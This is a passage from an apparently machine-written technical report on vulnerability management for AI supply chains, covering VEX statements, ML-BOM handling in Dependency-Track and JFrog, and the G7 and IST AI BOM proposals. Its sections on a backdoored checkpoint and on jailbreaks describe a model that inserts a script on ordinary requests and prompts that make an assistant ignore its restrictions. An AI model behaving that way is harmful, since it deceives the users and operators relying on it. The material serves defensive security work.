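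The first two justifications are wrong because the image contains Diffusers, including the flawed code. The third is wrong because the service runs that code whenever it loads a model.

The fourth justification fits because an attacker would need to put a file into a repository that the service loads. CISA allows this justification when an attacker would first have to exploit another vulnerability, such as a flaw in the internal server. Even if an intruder added a file to the repository, this would create a new commit, and the service would keep requesting the old one.

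Pinning does not fit the fifth justification, inline mitigation, which is for cases where an attacker can influence the flawed code but another control stops the attack. The choice between the fourth and fifth justifications can affect what a customer sees. DefectDojo, a tool for managing security findings, records the fourth as a false positive and the fifth as a mitigated problem.

The team needs evidence for each part of the claim:

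| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The service loads two internal models at fixed commits | Source code, checked against the AI BOM |
| Those commits contain no unexpected Python files | A list of the files in each commit |
| Users cannot choose another model or pipeline | Source code, including default settings |
| The running service does not contact outside hubs | Firewall rules and network logs |

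An SBOM could not support any of these claims. The AI BOM helps with the first only if it records each model's source and revision. The second needs particular care if the retailer fine-tuned the models from someone else's repository, because Python files could have come with the original.

The other two Diffusers CVEs need their own analysis. CVE-2026-45804 depends on a repository changing between two requests, so the pinned commits support the same justification. CVE-2026-44513 involves local folders and pipelines from a second repository. If `scene-maker` uses neither, `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` may fit better.

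This is a lot of work to avoid one upgrade. It makes sense if upgrading Diffusers would break the service or if thousands of customers would otherwise ask the same question. The team should install version 0.38.0 instead if it can do so that afternoon.

### The change that makes the statement false

In September, a developer adds a setting that lets marketing staff try any model on Hugging Face. An outsider can now control a repository that the service loads, so the service is affected. A new SBOM would still list the same packages and the same Diffusers version.

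The new build has a different image hash, so the July statement does not match it and the scanner should raise the alert again. If the team had identified the product only as `scene-maker`, the July statement would still hide the alert. The alert would also stay hidden if a script copied existing statements to each new build.

The team should then issue a new statement with the status `affected` and advice to disable the setting until the upgrade. It should not mark this build as unaffected again just because staff have returned to the internal models, since they could change the setting again without producing a new build or hash.

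A team that relies on this justification could therefore make the build fail whenever someone adds a model name, an unpinned revision or a `custom_pipeline` setting. The failure would prompt someone to review the statement before the new version goes live.

### A backdoored checkpoint

The software company in the earlier lineage example runs a developer assistant on `full-stack`, a merged model descended from the backdoored `coder-7b`. Suppose the company also sells the assistant, and customers ask whether it is affected.

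If the backdoor has no CVE, the company can create an identifier such as `EXAMPLE-2026-003`. OpenVEX permits private identifiers if everyone who exchanges the statements understands them. A customer's scanner would have no vulnerability record under that number, so it would have no alert to update.

The standard justifications also fit poorly. The company could claim `component_not_present` because the product does not include the `coder-7b` file, which would be literally true but misleading, since the merged weights may still contain the backdoor. To mark the vulnerable code as absent, the company would need evidence that training or merging had removed the backdoor.

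A backdoor also has no separate code that the company can show is never called, because the model uses the altered weights even for ordinary inputs. The execution-path justification would fit a product that kept `coder-7b` for emergencies but never loaded it. CISA gives a similar example of an old program file that a supplier keeps in case it has to undo an update.

Blocking the trigger may not be possible either. BadSeek, the public demonstration model, adds its script when a user makes an ordinary request for a web page, so no attacker has to send anything.

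If the company knows the trigger, it can test the assistant. If the backdoor never works in 300 independent attempts, the company can be 95% confident that the backdoor works less than about 1% of the time on similar prompts. But an attacker may be able to try thousands of times or find a kind of prompt the company didn't test.

The company should use `under_investigation` while it tests the assistant, and `affected` if it finds the backdoor or decides to replace the model as a precaution. It could justify `not_affected` much more easily for a product whose complete lineage does not include `coder-7b`.

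### A jailbreak

Jailbreaks also fit the format poorly because it is hard to define the vulnerability. If a researcher publishes a prompt that gets a customer-service assistant to ignore its restrictions, the supplier could give that exact prompt an identifier, block it and publish the status `fixed`. But someone could then change a few words and succeed again. If the identifier instead covered every similar prompt, the supplier could hardly ever show that the assistant was unaffected.

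The same prompt may also work on one attempt and fail on the next. VEX has no field for a success rate, but the supplier could write in the notes that the prompt succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts on a particular model version. A person could read this, but a scanner would probably ignore it. For a hosted model, the result might be out of date after the provider's next change.

A VEX statement works better if the jailbreak depends on a flaw in the surrounding application. For example, an assistant might let a prompt run commands on a server through a tool with its own CVE. A product without that tool could use `component_not_present`, regardless of what the model outputs. But CISA's guidance on justifications covers individual known vulnerabilities and excludes chained attacks involving future or unknown risks, so an assessment of the tool alone would not show that the whole assistant was safe.

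### Adding runtime evidence

Much of the evidence for `scene-maker` is about how the service behaves at runtime. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues built a system that collects such evidence and writes VEX statements in CSAF format (*Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, 2026). The system combines an SBOM and an AI BOM with records of network connections, loaded libraries, tool calls and access privileges.

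The system marks a vulnerability as affecting a product only if the vulnerable component is present, the product uses it while running, and the product's security rules allow the attack. For example, a product with a flawed web library counts as not affected if the attack needs an outside connection that the network rules block.

The researchers assembled about 10,000 component entries into synthetic workloads of 50, 500 and 5,000 components. About 62% of the entries came from real container images and public SBOMs, and the researchers generated the rest. They compared their system with ordinary matching of SBOM entries to CVEs:

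| Measure | SBOM matching | With AI BOM and runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Precision is the share of vulnerabilities the system marks "affected" that are also marked "affected" in the reference answers. Recall is the share of vulnerabilities marked "affected" in the reference answers that the system also finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.92 give an F1 of 0.94, while the reported figure is 0.93. Rounding, or averaging F1 over five test rounds, could explain the difference.

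False positives fell by 37% in the medium workloads and 42% in the large ones. If the precision and recall figures describe the same cases, false positives should have fallen by nearly 90%. Radanliev and colleagues tested both fixed rules and trained classifiers, so the figures may come from different versions of the system.

Adding the AI BOM and runtime evidence changed the outcome in 31% of AI-specific cases, those involving components such as models, prompts and tool connections. The paper also reports that 54% of AI-specific vulnerabilities could not be triggered under the test conditions. The two figures are hard to reconcile because ordinary matching had treated all of those vulnerabilities as needing action.

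The main limitation is that the researchers had no independent list of which vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. Instead, they wrote rules based on vulnerability documentation and the recorded conditions, then compared the trained classifiers' answers with the rules' answers. A precision of 0.96 therefore shows close agreement with the rules, and a classifier could score well by repeating a rule's mistakes.

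Twelve specialists separately reviewed 250 of the system's advisories and largely agreed with one another. This was a useful check, but some of the specialists came from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the researchers work.

A synthetic test like this can still show whether the parts work together and how much difference each kind of evidence makes. Adding the AI BOM alone improved precision by about 9 percentage points, and runtime records added another 12 to 15 points. Recording the evidence slowed workloads by 8.4% on average. The results were identical across 100 repeated runs. The test can't measure how often the system would be right about a real company's services.

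Runtime records can also disprove a claim that the flawed code never runs, but they can't prove it, because the test may have missed the occasions when the code runs. For example, a tool that staff use once a month could be absent from a week of records. A firewall rule that blocks the attack is better evidence, provided it stays in place.

When the researchers removed some of the records, the fixed rules tended to assign "not affected". The paper calls this conservative, but it is the riskier error for a security team because lost records can make a vulnerable product look safe. `under_investigation` would be the safer status, but the system assigns only the other three.

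It also would not have settled the question about `coder-7b`, because Radanliev and colleagues exclude poisoned models and training-time attacks unless they appear as something that runs in the deployed system.

### Statements published for models

The formats allow VEX statements about a model itself, rather than the software around it, but it is unclear whether any supplier publishes them.

Red Hat is a well-established publisher of VEX for software. Its *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* shows a file that lists container images as unaffected because they lack the vulnerable component. Its *Redefining security data* describes changes for 2026 under which Red Hat will name exact releases of its operating system instead of only the major version. Red Hat's assessment of Diffusers in two AI training images is close to a statement about a model, but it still concerns a software library.

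A VEX statement about a model would be most useful if it came from someone who had built a new model on a compromised base. The publisher of `full-stack-q4`, for example, could report whether the `coder-7b` backdoor still works in that file and how they tested it. But a publisher on a hub may be one person with no security team. Even established companies may choose not to issue statements. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing VEX as a business decision for most suppliers.

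### Trusting the author

Several practitioners at Miller and colleagues' summit did not know which VEX authors to trust. They noted that the large companies leading VEX production benefit from showing that vulnerabilities do not affect their products. They also complained that customers have very few ways to verify a statement, so they have to rely heavily on trust.

Suppliers can make honest mistakes too. A report in Red Hat's issue tracker describes a gap in its VEX data that would make scanners miss vulnerabilities on some versions of its operating system. Red Hat also says that it works at the level of source packages when deciding whether a product is affected, and that it hopes eventually to report on individual libraries and files.

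CISA describes a VEX statement as an assertion that customers may accept or reject. A valid signature does not make the assertion true. Customers can also set different rules for different justifications. For example, a customer might accept `component_not_present` after its own scan does not find the component, but ask for evidence before accepting that an attacker cannot control the code.

Some tools produce evidence along with the statement. Go's vulnerability checker, govulncheck, can write an OpenVEX file reporting that it found no calls to the vulnerable code. This is more informative than a supplier's bare claim, though the customer still has to trust that someone ran the tool on the right version.

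At the summit, one participant suggested auditing suppliers, and several wanted more openness about statements that turn out to be wrong. A record of these errors could be particularly useful for models, because customers have few other ways to judge a supplier's testing. It would take time to build and would miss errors that nobody discovers.

A customer that runs the product can also test some claims. If a supplier says its image service loads only models included with the product, the customer can block access to outside hubs and check that every feature still works. Leaving the block in place would also stop later updates from downloading models from those hubs.

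## Dependency-Track: what happens when it receives a machine-learning BOM

A company with hundreds of applications can't compare every new disclosure with every inventory by hand. Dependency-Track, a free open-source platform from the OWASP Foundation, automates the comparison for ordinary software. The company uploads a CycloneDX file for each application. Dependency-Track stores each file's contents as a project and keeps checking the listed components against new vulnerability data. More than 20,000 organizations use it, according to Dependency-Track's *An intelligent component analysis platform*.

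Dependency-Track's feature list covers libraries, frameworks, applications, containers, operating systems, firmware, hardware and services, but not models. The June 2026 announcement of version 5.0 calls the platform "the natural place to inventory" AI models, among other things, but this describes a goal rather than a current feature.

A company can still upload an ML-BOM to Dependency-Track because it is a CycloneDX file. The insurer's sample record shows how much of an ML-BOM the tool can use.

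### Uploading the record

Suppose the insurer's build system uploads the claims assistant's record after every build. Dependency-Track first checks the file against the CycloneDX schema, which defines the fields a file may contain. Version 4.11 introduced this check (Dependency-Track, 2024). Earlier versions accepted some malformed files, and users were confused when a later step failed.

The sample record uses CycloneDX 1.7, which Dependency-Track supports from version 5.1.0. Earlier versions should reject the upload with an error. If the build script ignores the error, the project keeps its old record or has none. The security team should turn on the notification for failed validation, which was added in version 4.12.

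In version 5.1.0 or later, the sample should pass the schema check once someone replaces its shortened hashes with full ones, since CycloneDX allows models and datasets as component types. That check covers only the record's form, so an entry with the wrong revision still passes.

It is less clear what Dependency-Track keeps after that. A platform can accept a CycloneDX version without using all its fields. The goal of Dependency-Track's *Support Import of CycloneDX 1.6 BOMs* was to import files without errors and keep existing functions working, leaving the format's new features to other requests. Dependency-Track (2026) lists the changes from version 4.12.0 (October 2024) to 4.14.3 (July 2026), which include two fixes to the database's rules for component types but nothing about machine-learning models.

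The insurer can check for itself what Dependency-Track keeps by uploading the record, exporting the project in the newest format available and comparing the two files. If the model card, the adapter's pedigree and the nested file hashes appear in the export, Dependency-Track has kept them. A missing field is harder to interpret, because the export may omit data that is still in the database.

Component properties are a safer place for extra information because Dependency-Track has supported them since version 4.11. The retailer in the Diffusers example could keep its `custom_pipeline` setting there. CycloneDX also defines a property that marks a component as a tokenizer. Before version 4.12.7, however, Dependency-Track lost these properties when a user cloned a project, for instance to start the next version.

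### Matching entries to vulnerability sources

Dependency-Track uses only a small part of the record to look for vulnerabilities. According to Dependency-Track's *Vulnerability analysis*, it builds a new list of the project's components, with names, versions and identifiers such as purls, and passes it to analyzers, the programs that check components against vulnerability data. When an analyzer reports a match, Dependency-Track records a finding, which links one component to one vulnerability.

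A component's identifier determines which sources can match it. Dependency-Track's *About vulnerability data sources* explains that version 5 matches GitHub's advisories and OSV by purl, and the US National Vulnerability Database by CPE. For a purl match, the type, publisher and name must be identical. Dependency-Track does not evaluate components with neither identifier.

| Entry in the insurer's record | Identifier | What the vulnerability check can do |
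|---|---|---|
| `example-serve` 1.8.2 | PyPI purl | Compare it with advisories from GitHub, OSV and others |
| `example-lab/base-7b` | Hugging Face purl | Look for an exact match, but OSV's format has no place for model hubs |
| `model.safetensors` and `tokenizer.json` | Hash only | Nothing |
| `claims-adapter` | Hash only | Nothing |
| `claims-letters` | Name and version only | Nothing |

In practice, the check works only for the serving library.

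Turning on more sources would probably not change this. Dependency-Track's *Vulnerability Analyzers* lists 14 package types for Sonatype's OSS Index and 12 for Snyk, and neither list includes Hugging Face. Flashpoint's VulnDB uses CPEs, which the sample record does not have. The insurer may not want to send the names of private models to these outside services, and it can prevent that by marking a component as internal.

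Version 4 could also use fuzzy matching for components without a CPE, which might occasionally have matched a model to a vulnerability record containing a similar name. Dependency-Track's *About changes in v5* lists fuzzy matching as a removed feature.

If a source reports a new flaw in `example-serve`, Dependency-Track can alert the team by email, Slack or another channel. The team gets two findings if GitHub and OSV both list the flaw, because Dependency-Track shows that the two records are related but does not merge them. After deciding whether the flaw matters, the team can export its decision as a VEX statement. Since version 5.1.0, these exports name the affected component instead of only the project.

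The insurer can get these alerts without uploading the record again. Version 4.14 rechecks every component daily, and 5.1.0 continuously rechecks projects whose last check is out of date. This is particularly useful for an application that nobody has rebuilt for a year.

### A tampered model that triggers no alert

Suppose a security company reports in a blog post that an intruder took over example-lab's account and uploaded altered weights for `base-7b`. The post gives the revision (4b1d9e7) and the SHA-256 hash of the weights file (c07a51e). Nobody has assigned a CVE.

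Dependency-Track rechecks the claims assistant that night and raises no alert, because no vulnerability source lists the model. The insurer's record identifies the exact model revision, but an automatic alert also requires a matching entry in a vulnerability source.

Someone who has read the post can find the match in minutes with Dependency-Track's component search, which shows the projects that contain a given component. The security team can search by name, purl or hash. Searching for the name `base-7b` would also find other revisions, while the full purl would find only the one in the post. The search needs a good record and someone who knows what to look for, but it doesn't need a vulnerability source.

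The search may still miss models that are only ancestors of the one in use. The software company in the lineage example runs `full-stack-q4`, which descends from the backdoored `coder-7b`. None of the built-in rule conditions in Dependency-Track's *Component policies* covers a model's pedigree, datasets or model card. The company could list each ancestor as a separate component, searchable by purl. The inventory would then include models that the product does not contain, so those entries would need clear labels.

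The insurer can also turn the blog post into an automatic alert. Dependency-Track has a private vulnerability repository where a company can define its own vulnerabilities, and findings from it behave like those from public sources. This repository could hold the internal register that Keller recommends for AI problems without a CVE.

The private entry should list each bad revision instead of a range. Dependency-Track's *Condition expressions* lists version schemes for Linux packages, Go, Java and JavaScript, and a generic one, but none for model revisions. The insurer should test the entry on a project that contains the model, because Dependency-Track's developers may not have considered Hugging Face purls.

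### A policy rule for the file hash

The same weights could reappear under another name, as the timdedid model did. A component policy is a rule that Dependency-Track applies to every component, and Dependency-Track's documentation suggests using one to identify known malicious components. The insurer's rule might have these settings:

```
Policy:       Tampered base-7b weights
Applies to:   all projects
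Operator:     ANY
State:        FAIL

Condition 1:  COMPONENT_HASH
              { "algorithm": "SHA-256", "value": "c07a51e" }

Condition 2:  PACKAGE_URL  MATCHES
              ^pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@4b1d9e7.*
```

With the operator `ANY`, either condition is enough. The hash can match a renamed copy, and the purl can match a record that has no hash. The `.*` at the end allows for extra text after the revision, such as the address of an internal server.

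The `FAIL` state lets the build system stop a release that contains the model. The insurer shouldn't limit the rule to the latest version of each project, because an older version may still be running.

According to Dependency-Track's *About component policies*, a saved rule applies to each project at its next analysis, which happens after an upload, on schedule or when someone starts it manually. Until then, the project keeps its existing results. On the day of the disclosure, the team should therefore search first, then start an analysis of its most important projects. Manual requests go ahead of the others in the queue.

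The team should also test the rule with a harmless hash in the same position as the weights hash. In the sample record, the weights hash c07a51e belongs to `model.safetensors`, which is nested inside the model's entry. If the test does not trigger the rule, the insurer needs to put the weights hash on the model's own entry.

Dependency-Track classes hash and purl matches as "operational" violations rather than "security" ones. A team that has filtered its alerts to security violations would not hear about the tampered model. To avoid this, the team can write the condition as an expression and choose the security class itself:

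```
component.sha256 == "c07a51e"
```

An expression treats a missing hash as empty text, so it returns false both for a model with a different hash and for a model with no recorded hash.

### Three meanings of an empty result

Dependency-Track shows no findings for the insurer's complaints chatbot. The chatbot may be safe, or it may use a malicious model that no vulnerability source covers. Its record may also omit the model, or list it without a usable identifier.

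Dependency-Track also ends the analysis early and produces no findings if it can't analyze any of a project's components. A vulnerability policy, which automatically applies a decision to findings, can suppress a new finding before Dependency-Track sends an alert. Version 5 can also delete inactive project versions on a schedule, so a search in December may not show what the chatbot contained in September unless the insurer has set Dependency-Track to keep those versions long enough.

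The findings tool DefectDojo has a similar problem. According to its CycloneDX documentation, a valid file can produce no findings if it lists components but no vulnerabilities.

Dependency-Track handles empty results well when they come from a failed analyzer. It keeps that analyzer's earlier findings and sends an error notification, because a missing result does not mean that the vulnerability is gone.

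Its integrity check goes further. This check compares the hash in a BOM with the hash that the package's public repository reports. Dependency-Track's *About component integrity verification* describes five results: passed, failed, unknown because the two sides used different hash algorithms, no hash in the BOM, and no hash from the repository. The check supports only Maven, npm and PyPI, so it cannot verify a model from Hugging Face. But a platform could report vulnerability checks in much the same way:

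| Status | When the platform would show it | What the team would do |
|---|---|---|
| No match | A source covers this type of component, and its latest check succeeded | Nothing for now |
| Not covered | The component has a purl, but no enabled source covers that type | Search by hand after each disclosure |
| No identifier | The component has neither a purl nor a CPE | Complete the record |
| Out of date | The latest check failed or is too old | Run it again |
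| Suppressed | A policy or an earlier decision hid the finding | Review the decision |

In the insurer's record, `example-serve` would show "no match", the base model "not covered" and the adapter "no identifier". Even "no match" would not prove that the library is safe, since a source that covers PyPI may not list every flaw.

Dependency-Track has much of the information it would need for this. It stores the identifiers, and since 5.1.0 it has shown when each project's last upload and last analysis took place. It would also need a list of the component types that each source covers.

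Until a platform offers such statuses, the insurer can write a rule to find models without a hash:

```
component.purl.matches("^pkg:huggingface/.*")
  && !has(component.sha256)
```

This rule would flag the base model in the sample record, because its hashes are on the files inside the entry. It can't find a model that has no entry. To find such a model, the insurer needs a separate list to compare with, such as its register of services or the contents of its model servers.

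A platform should also let people record that they don't know something. According to DefectDojo's *Working with SBOMs (Pro)*, DefectDojo stores "unknown" as an answer for suppliers and support dates, and does not guess a support date from a version number. The same approach would suit training data that a model's supplier has withheld.

### JFrog AI Catalog

JFrog AI Catalog collects much of a model's record itself instead of relying on an upload. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* lists 13 fields for this record, including the model's purl, version, supplier, dataset and license. JFrog fills in many of them from training logs, Hugging Face model cards or details of hosted services. Users can export the record as CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0.

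This saves work and should leave fewer fields empty, but the 13 fields do not include a parent model, a tokenizer or a chat template. A company with a complete JFrog record could therefore still be unable to use it to find the descendants of a backdoored model. The record also has no separate field for file hashes, although the version can be a hash of the weights.

| | Dependency-Track | JFrog AI Catalog |
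|---|---|---|
| How the record arrives | Someone uploads a CycloneDX file | JFrog collects it when a company registers a model or creates a version |
| Scope of a record | One project version | One version of a custom model, or all of a downloaded or hosted model |
| File hashes | Twelve algorithms | Possible as the model's version |
| Vulnerability information | Public and commercial sources, plus private entries | A "Risk Assessment" field that users can edit |
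| Link to deployments | Projects and tags that staff maintain | A "Deployments" tab for builds of custom models |

JFrog's "Deployments" tab addresses a weakness of Dependency-Track, where a project can show that an application contains a model without showing which servers run it. However, JFrog lists this tab only for builds of a company's own models, and public disclosures are more likely to concern models the company downloaded. Each downloaded model has a single record, so a company that uses two revisions of a model should check whether it can tell them apart.

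The "Risk Assessment" field can describe known vulnerabilities, but free text would be hard for a scanner to match. A buyer should ask whether the catalog also shows detections from Xray, JFrog's separate scanner.

A company could export its JFrog records to Dependency-Track and search everything in one place, but the purls may not match those in advisories. JFrog's examples are `pkg:jfrog-ml/credit_risk_catboost@v005` for a custom model and `pkg:generic/google/gemini-2.0-flash` for a hosted one. An advisory that used a different purl type for either model would not match. Dependency-Track's list of purl types for Snyk includes `generic`, so it could send Snyk the Gemini entry, but Snyk might not have any information about the model.

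### Imports and controls on other platforms

Other security tools can also lose model information during import. *SBOM Schema Import*, from the software security company Mend, says the company's CycloneDX import processes only components of type "library". It would import `example-serve` from the insurer's record and ignore the models and the dataset. It also extracts only SHA-1 hashes, while the sample uses SHA-256.

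According to Black Duck's *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) report*, its import ignores every hash after a component's first. A company might record both SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes to prepare for cases like nullifAI, where the only published hashes were SHA-1. After an import into Black Duck, only the first hash listed would remain.

Some newer products have controls designed for models. OPSWAT's *SBOM release notes* (2026) describe an October update that lets customers block AI models by type or base model. This could help block models built on a backdoored base if the records name the base correctly. Snyk says its Evo product builds AI BOMs by scanning code repositories and employees' machines, then uses them in policy checks. If the scans work well, they could find models that a developer downloaded without telling anyone, such as the fake Privacy Filter.

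These descriptions come from the suppliers, so a company should test each platform with its own records before choosing one. It could upload one application with a known model, search for the model by name, purl and hash, and then add a rule for the hash. It should repeat the test with a renamed model and with a missing hash, because these records are the most likely to fail during an incident.

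## The G7 list and the IST proposal: what suppliers would record and answer

Unlike responders in most of the earlier examples, an organization that buys AI inside a product or calls it over the internet often has no model files to search, so it has to ask the supplier whether it is exposed. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of information to record about AI systems. In June, Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, criticized that list, proposed a smaller one and suggested requiring suppliers to answer questions about their components.

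### Embedded and hosted models

An embedded model is part of a product that the customer runs, such as a call-recording system with its own speech model. The customer may be able to find the model file and compute its hash, but the supplier may have converted, renamed or encrypted it. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, and the customer sees only its responses. Sometimes the customer installs a product that calls a third company's hosted model, so a question about exposure has to go through two suppliers.

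A hosted model can also change without any action by the customer, so a customer reading an advisory needs to know what the supplier was running in the weeks before it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) notes that cloud software changes so often that delivering an SBOM after every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers. Suppliers could instead keep dated snapshots and provide them through an API that other software can query.

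### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 list has 50 elements in seven groups, although IST counts 48 elements. Ten elements describe the inventory document, 13 describe models and ten describe datasets. The rest cover the whole system, its infrastructure, security and performance.

Under the G7 list, each model should have at least one identifier, such as a purl, and the inventory should include every identifier the model has. This would help when two tools use different purls for the same model. A commit hash is optional.

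Lineage gets much less attention. It shares a single "Model description" field with the model's capabilities and limitations, so a supplier could write "fine-tuned from a leading open model" without naming a model the customer could search for.

The G7 agencies call the elements "not mandatory". They also acknowledge that an inventory is not enough unless it is connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the list to change as AI develops.

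### IST's objection and its shorter list

IST argues that the G7 list sets no minimum standard because nobody has to follow it. It contrasts the list with the 2021 minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) presented as a baseline. Friedman, who led SBOM work at both NTIA and CISA, has a stake in this comparison.

The G7 list's voluntary status seems to be the weaker part of the objection. CISA's 2026 list for ordinary software creates no new requirements either, but it is a usable baseline because a customer can copy it into a contract and check whether a supplier has complied. That is harder with the G7 list because some of its fields are vague. IST gives "security controls" as an example. It is also unclear where the Diffusers library belongs. A supplier could reasonably list it under system components, model description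 or infrastructure software, so a customer's search tool would have to check all three.

IST's sample legislation names 21 fields for officials to consider, nine for models and 12 for datasets, and IST wants a full SBOM as well. The G7 list has 23 fields for models and datasets, only two more. Compared with the G7 list, IST mainly leaves out performance measures, security controls and other descriptions of the whole system.

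The more important difference for a responder is that the IST proposal has a separate field for model lineage. It also separates a model's origin (who made it) from its supplier (where the company got it), so a company using a Hugging Face model through Google's Vertex AI would record both the original publisher and Google. The G7 list has a field for the producer but none for where the company got the model.

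### Both lists against the five disclosures

| Disclosure | Match on the G7 list | Match on the IST list | Missing or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI repository | Model identifier | Model identifiers | Hashes of scripts stored beside the model |
| Altered GGUF models | Model hash value | Integrity reference | A separate entry for the chat template |
| Diffusers vulnerabilities | Infrastructure software, or the ordinary SBOM | The ordinary SBOM | Settings such as `custom_pipeline` |
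| Backdoored base model | Model description, if it names the parent | Model lineage | The parent's revision and the quantization in use |
| Withdrawal of LAION-5B | Dataset name, dataset dependency relationship | Dataset name, data lineage | When the developer downloaded the images |

Both lists have a place for the most important fact in each case, but a supplier can fill it in too loosely to be useful. For example, a hash of a whole GGUF file covers the chat template, but the G7 also accepts a hash of the weights alone. CISA's rules for ordinary SBOMs let suppliers leave out files that are not code, although they may include security-relevant configuration files. A supplier that treats the template as configuration could therefore follow all of this guidance and never record the template.

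The LAION-5B row depends on data lineage, which IST groups with the fields that need more work before suppliers can record them consistently. Without that field, a supplier could truthfully list only a subset's name. A customer who cares about this should ask for the names of parent datasets in the contract instead of waiting for a standard.

Neither list would help much with the fake OpenAI repository, because a supplier's product inventory does not cover developers' laptops.

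### Known unknowns and withheld training data

Many suppliers will leave the dataset fields empty. According to IST, many of the largest commercial model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of sources, and copyright holders might use it to bring claims. The information is therefore often missing for the most widely used models.

IST would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark each gap as a "known unknown", to record that they do not know the information or will not disclose it. For ordinary SBOMs, CISA goes further in its July 2026 list, asking suppliers to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld and to give customers a way to ask about withheld security information. Customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is withheld.

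The distinction matters to a customer who has just read about LAION-5B:

| Supplier's entry for training data | What the customer can do |
|---|---|
| A dataset's name and version | Compare it with the list of affected names |
| "Withheld" | Ask the supplier to check its own records |
| "Unknown" | Ask the model's original developer, or consider replacing the model |
| Nothing | Ask the supplier whether the data is unknown or withheld |

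A supplier can answer a question about LAION-5B without publishing its full list of datasets. It might still refuse if customers asked about so many datasets that their questions amounted to a request for the list.

### A duty to know and answer

IST thinks governments should not wait for agreement on the fields. Its sample contract language would require a supplier to keep an inventory of its AI system's software, models, datasets, tools and services. The inventory would have to support a "timely assessment" when a new problem appears. The supplier could use an AI BOM or any other internal record. The payment card industry already has a similar rule requiring companies to inventory custom software and the third-party components in it.

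Customers could then make two kinds of request. They could ask the supplier to assess newly published risks, such as a malicious model, or ask whether its products contain a particular component. Suppose an advisory names revision 4b1d9e7 of example-lab's `base-7b`. The insurer might ask its call-recording supplier:

1. Has any product or service you provided to us since October 1 used this revision, or a model made from it?
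2. If so, on which dates?
3. Did you search by purl, file hash or lineage?
4. Which of your models or suppliers could you not check?

The insurer should not accept a reply that the product "has no known vulnerabilities", because malicious models usually have no CVE. The fourth question is needed because a supplier that has checked only its own models may also rely on a model hosted by someone else.

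Because the supplier keeps the records, the customer has to trust its statement that they exist and are adequate, a weakness IST acknowledges. Contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would give suppliers some reason to be honest. "Timely" also needs a specific time limit, since a supplier might consider three weeks reasonable when the customer has to decide that night whether to disconnect a service.

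IST therefore treats the duty to answer as a step toward requiring suppliers to share AI BOMs. Its sample legislation gives officials 540 days to set the minimum fields and another 180 days to start changing procurement rules, so customers would wait almost two years to see the benefit.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including software. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, gives the main dates:

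- **December 2024:** the Act entered into force.
- **September 11, 2026:** manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents.
- **December 11, 2027:** most other duties begin, including technical documentation.

CISA notes that this documentation must include an SBOM. The Act defines an SBOM by the components in a product's software and does not specifically mention models or datasets. A model shipped inside a product could arguably count as a component, but a dataset that never left the developer's servers probably would not. A hosted model sold purely as a service may fall outside the Act.

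The Act also does not oblige manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, so customers who want one should still ask for it in the contract.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering models and datasets. IST explains that suppliers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must document the software components, training methods, datasets and where the data came from. The Act does not specifically require an AI BOM. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that suppliers must pass some of this information to the organizations that use their systems. These duties were not yet in effect when the summary appeared in June.

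### US procurement rules

The United States has no general requirement for AI BOMs, and it has loosened its rules for federal software purchases. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew instructions that required agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers, according to Morgan Lewis. Each agency now decides, based on risk, what to request.

Medical devices are an exception. Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for certain connected devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The SBOM should include a library that loads models, but it might not include a model the manufacturer trained itself.

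The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles is the closest to IST's proposed duty to answer. The department first proposed that companies submit a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department let them keep their supply-chain records and provide them on request. Only the department can request the records, so the rule does not help customers get them.

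Defense procurement may change sooner. The reporter Sara Friedman noted in *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill* (2025) that a House draft of the fiscal 2026 defense bill included an SBOM requirement for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no such requirement in its summary of the final law. The law directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for buying AI and bans the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A contractor without lineage records could have trouble showing that a renamed model did not come from DeepSeek.

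In June 2026 Representative Bynum of Oregon proposed a much more specific rule for the fiscal 2027 bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would require AI contractors to submit a bill of materials before receiving a contract and an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The amendment includes 20 of IST's 21 fields, although IST advised against fixing particular fields in law. It would also require details of each model's deployment and of what any AI agents can read, write or execute.

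The amendment was only a proposal. The full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but Congress still had to agree on a final text. The House Republican Cloakroom's summary, *H.R. 8800*, shows that the House did adopt a 72-hour deadline for some defense contractors to report Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware on their networks, but it does not mention models.

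### What a supplier's list leaves out

CyberMaterial points out that an AI BOM shows what a vendor claims is inside a system. It does not prove that the vendor disclosed everything or that the list matches what is running. VEX statements have the same problem.

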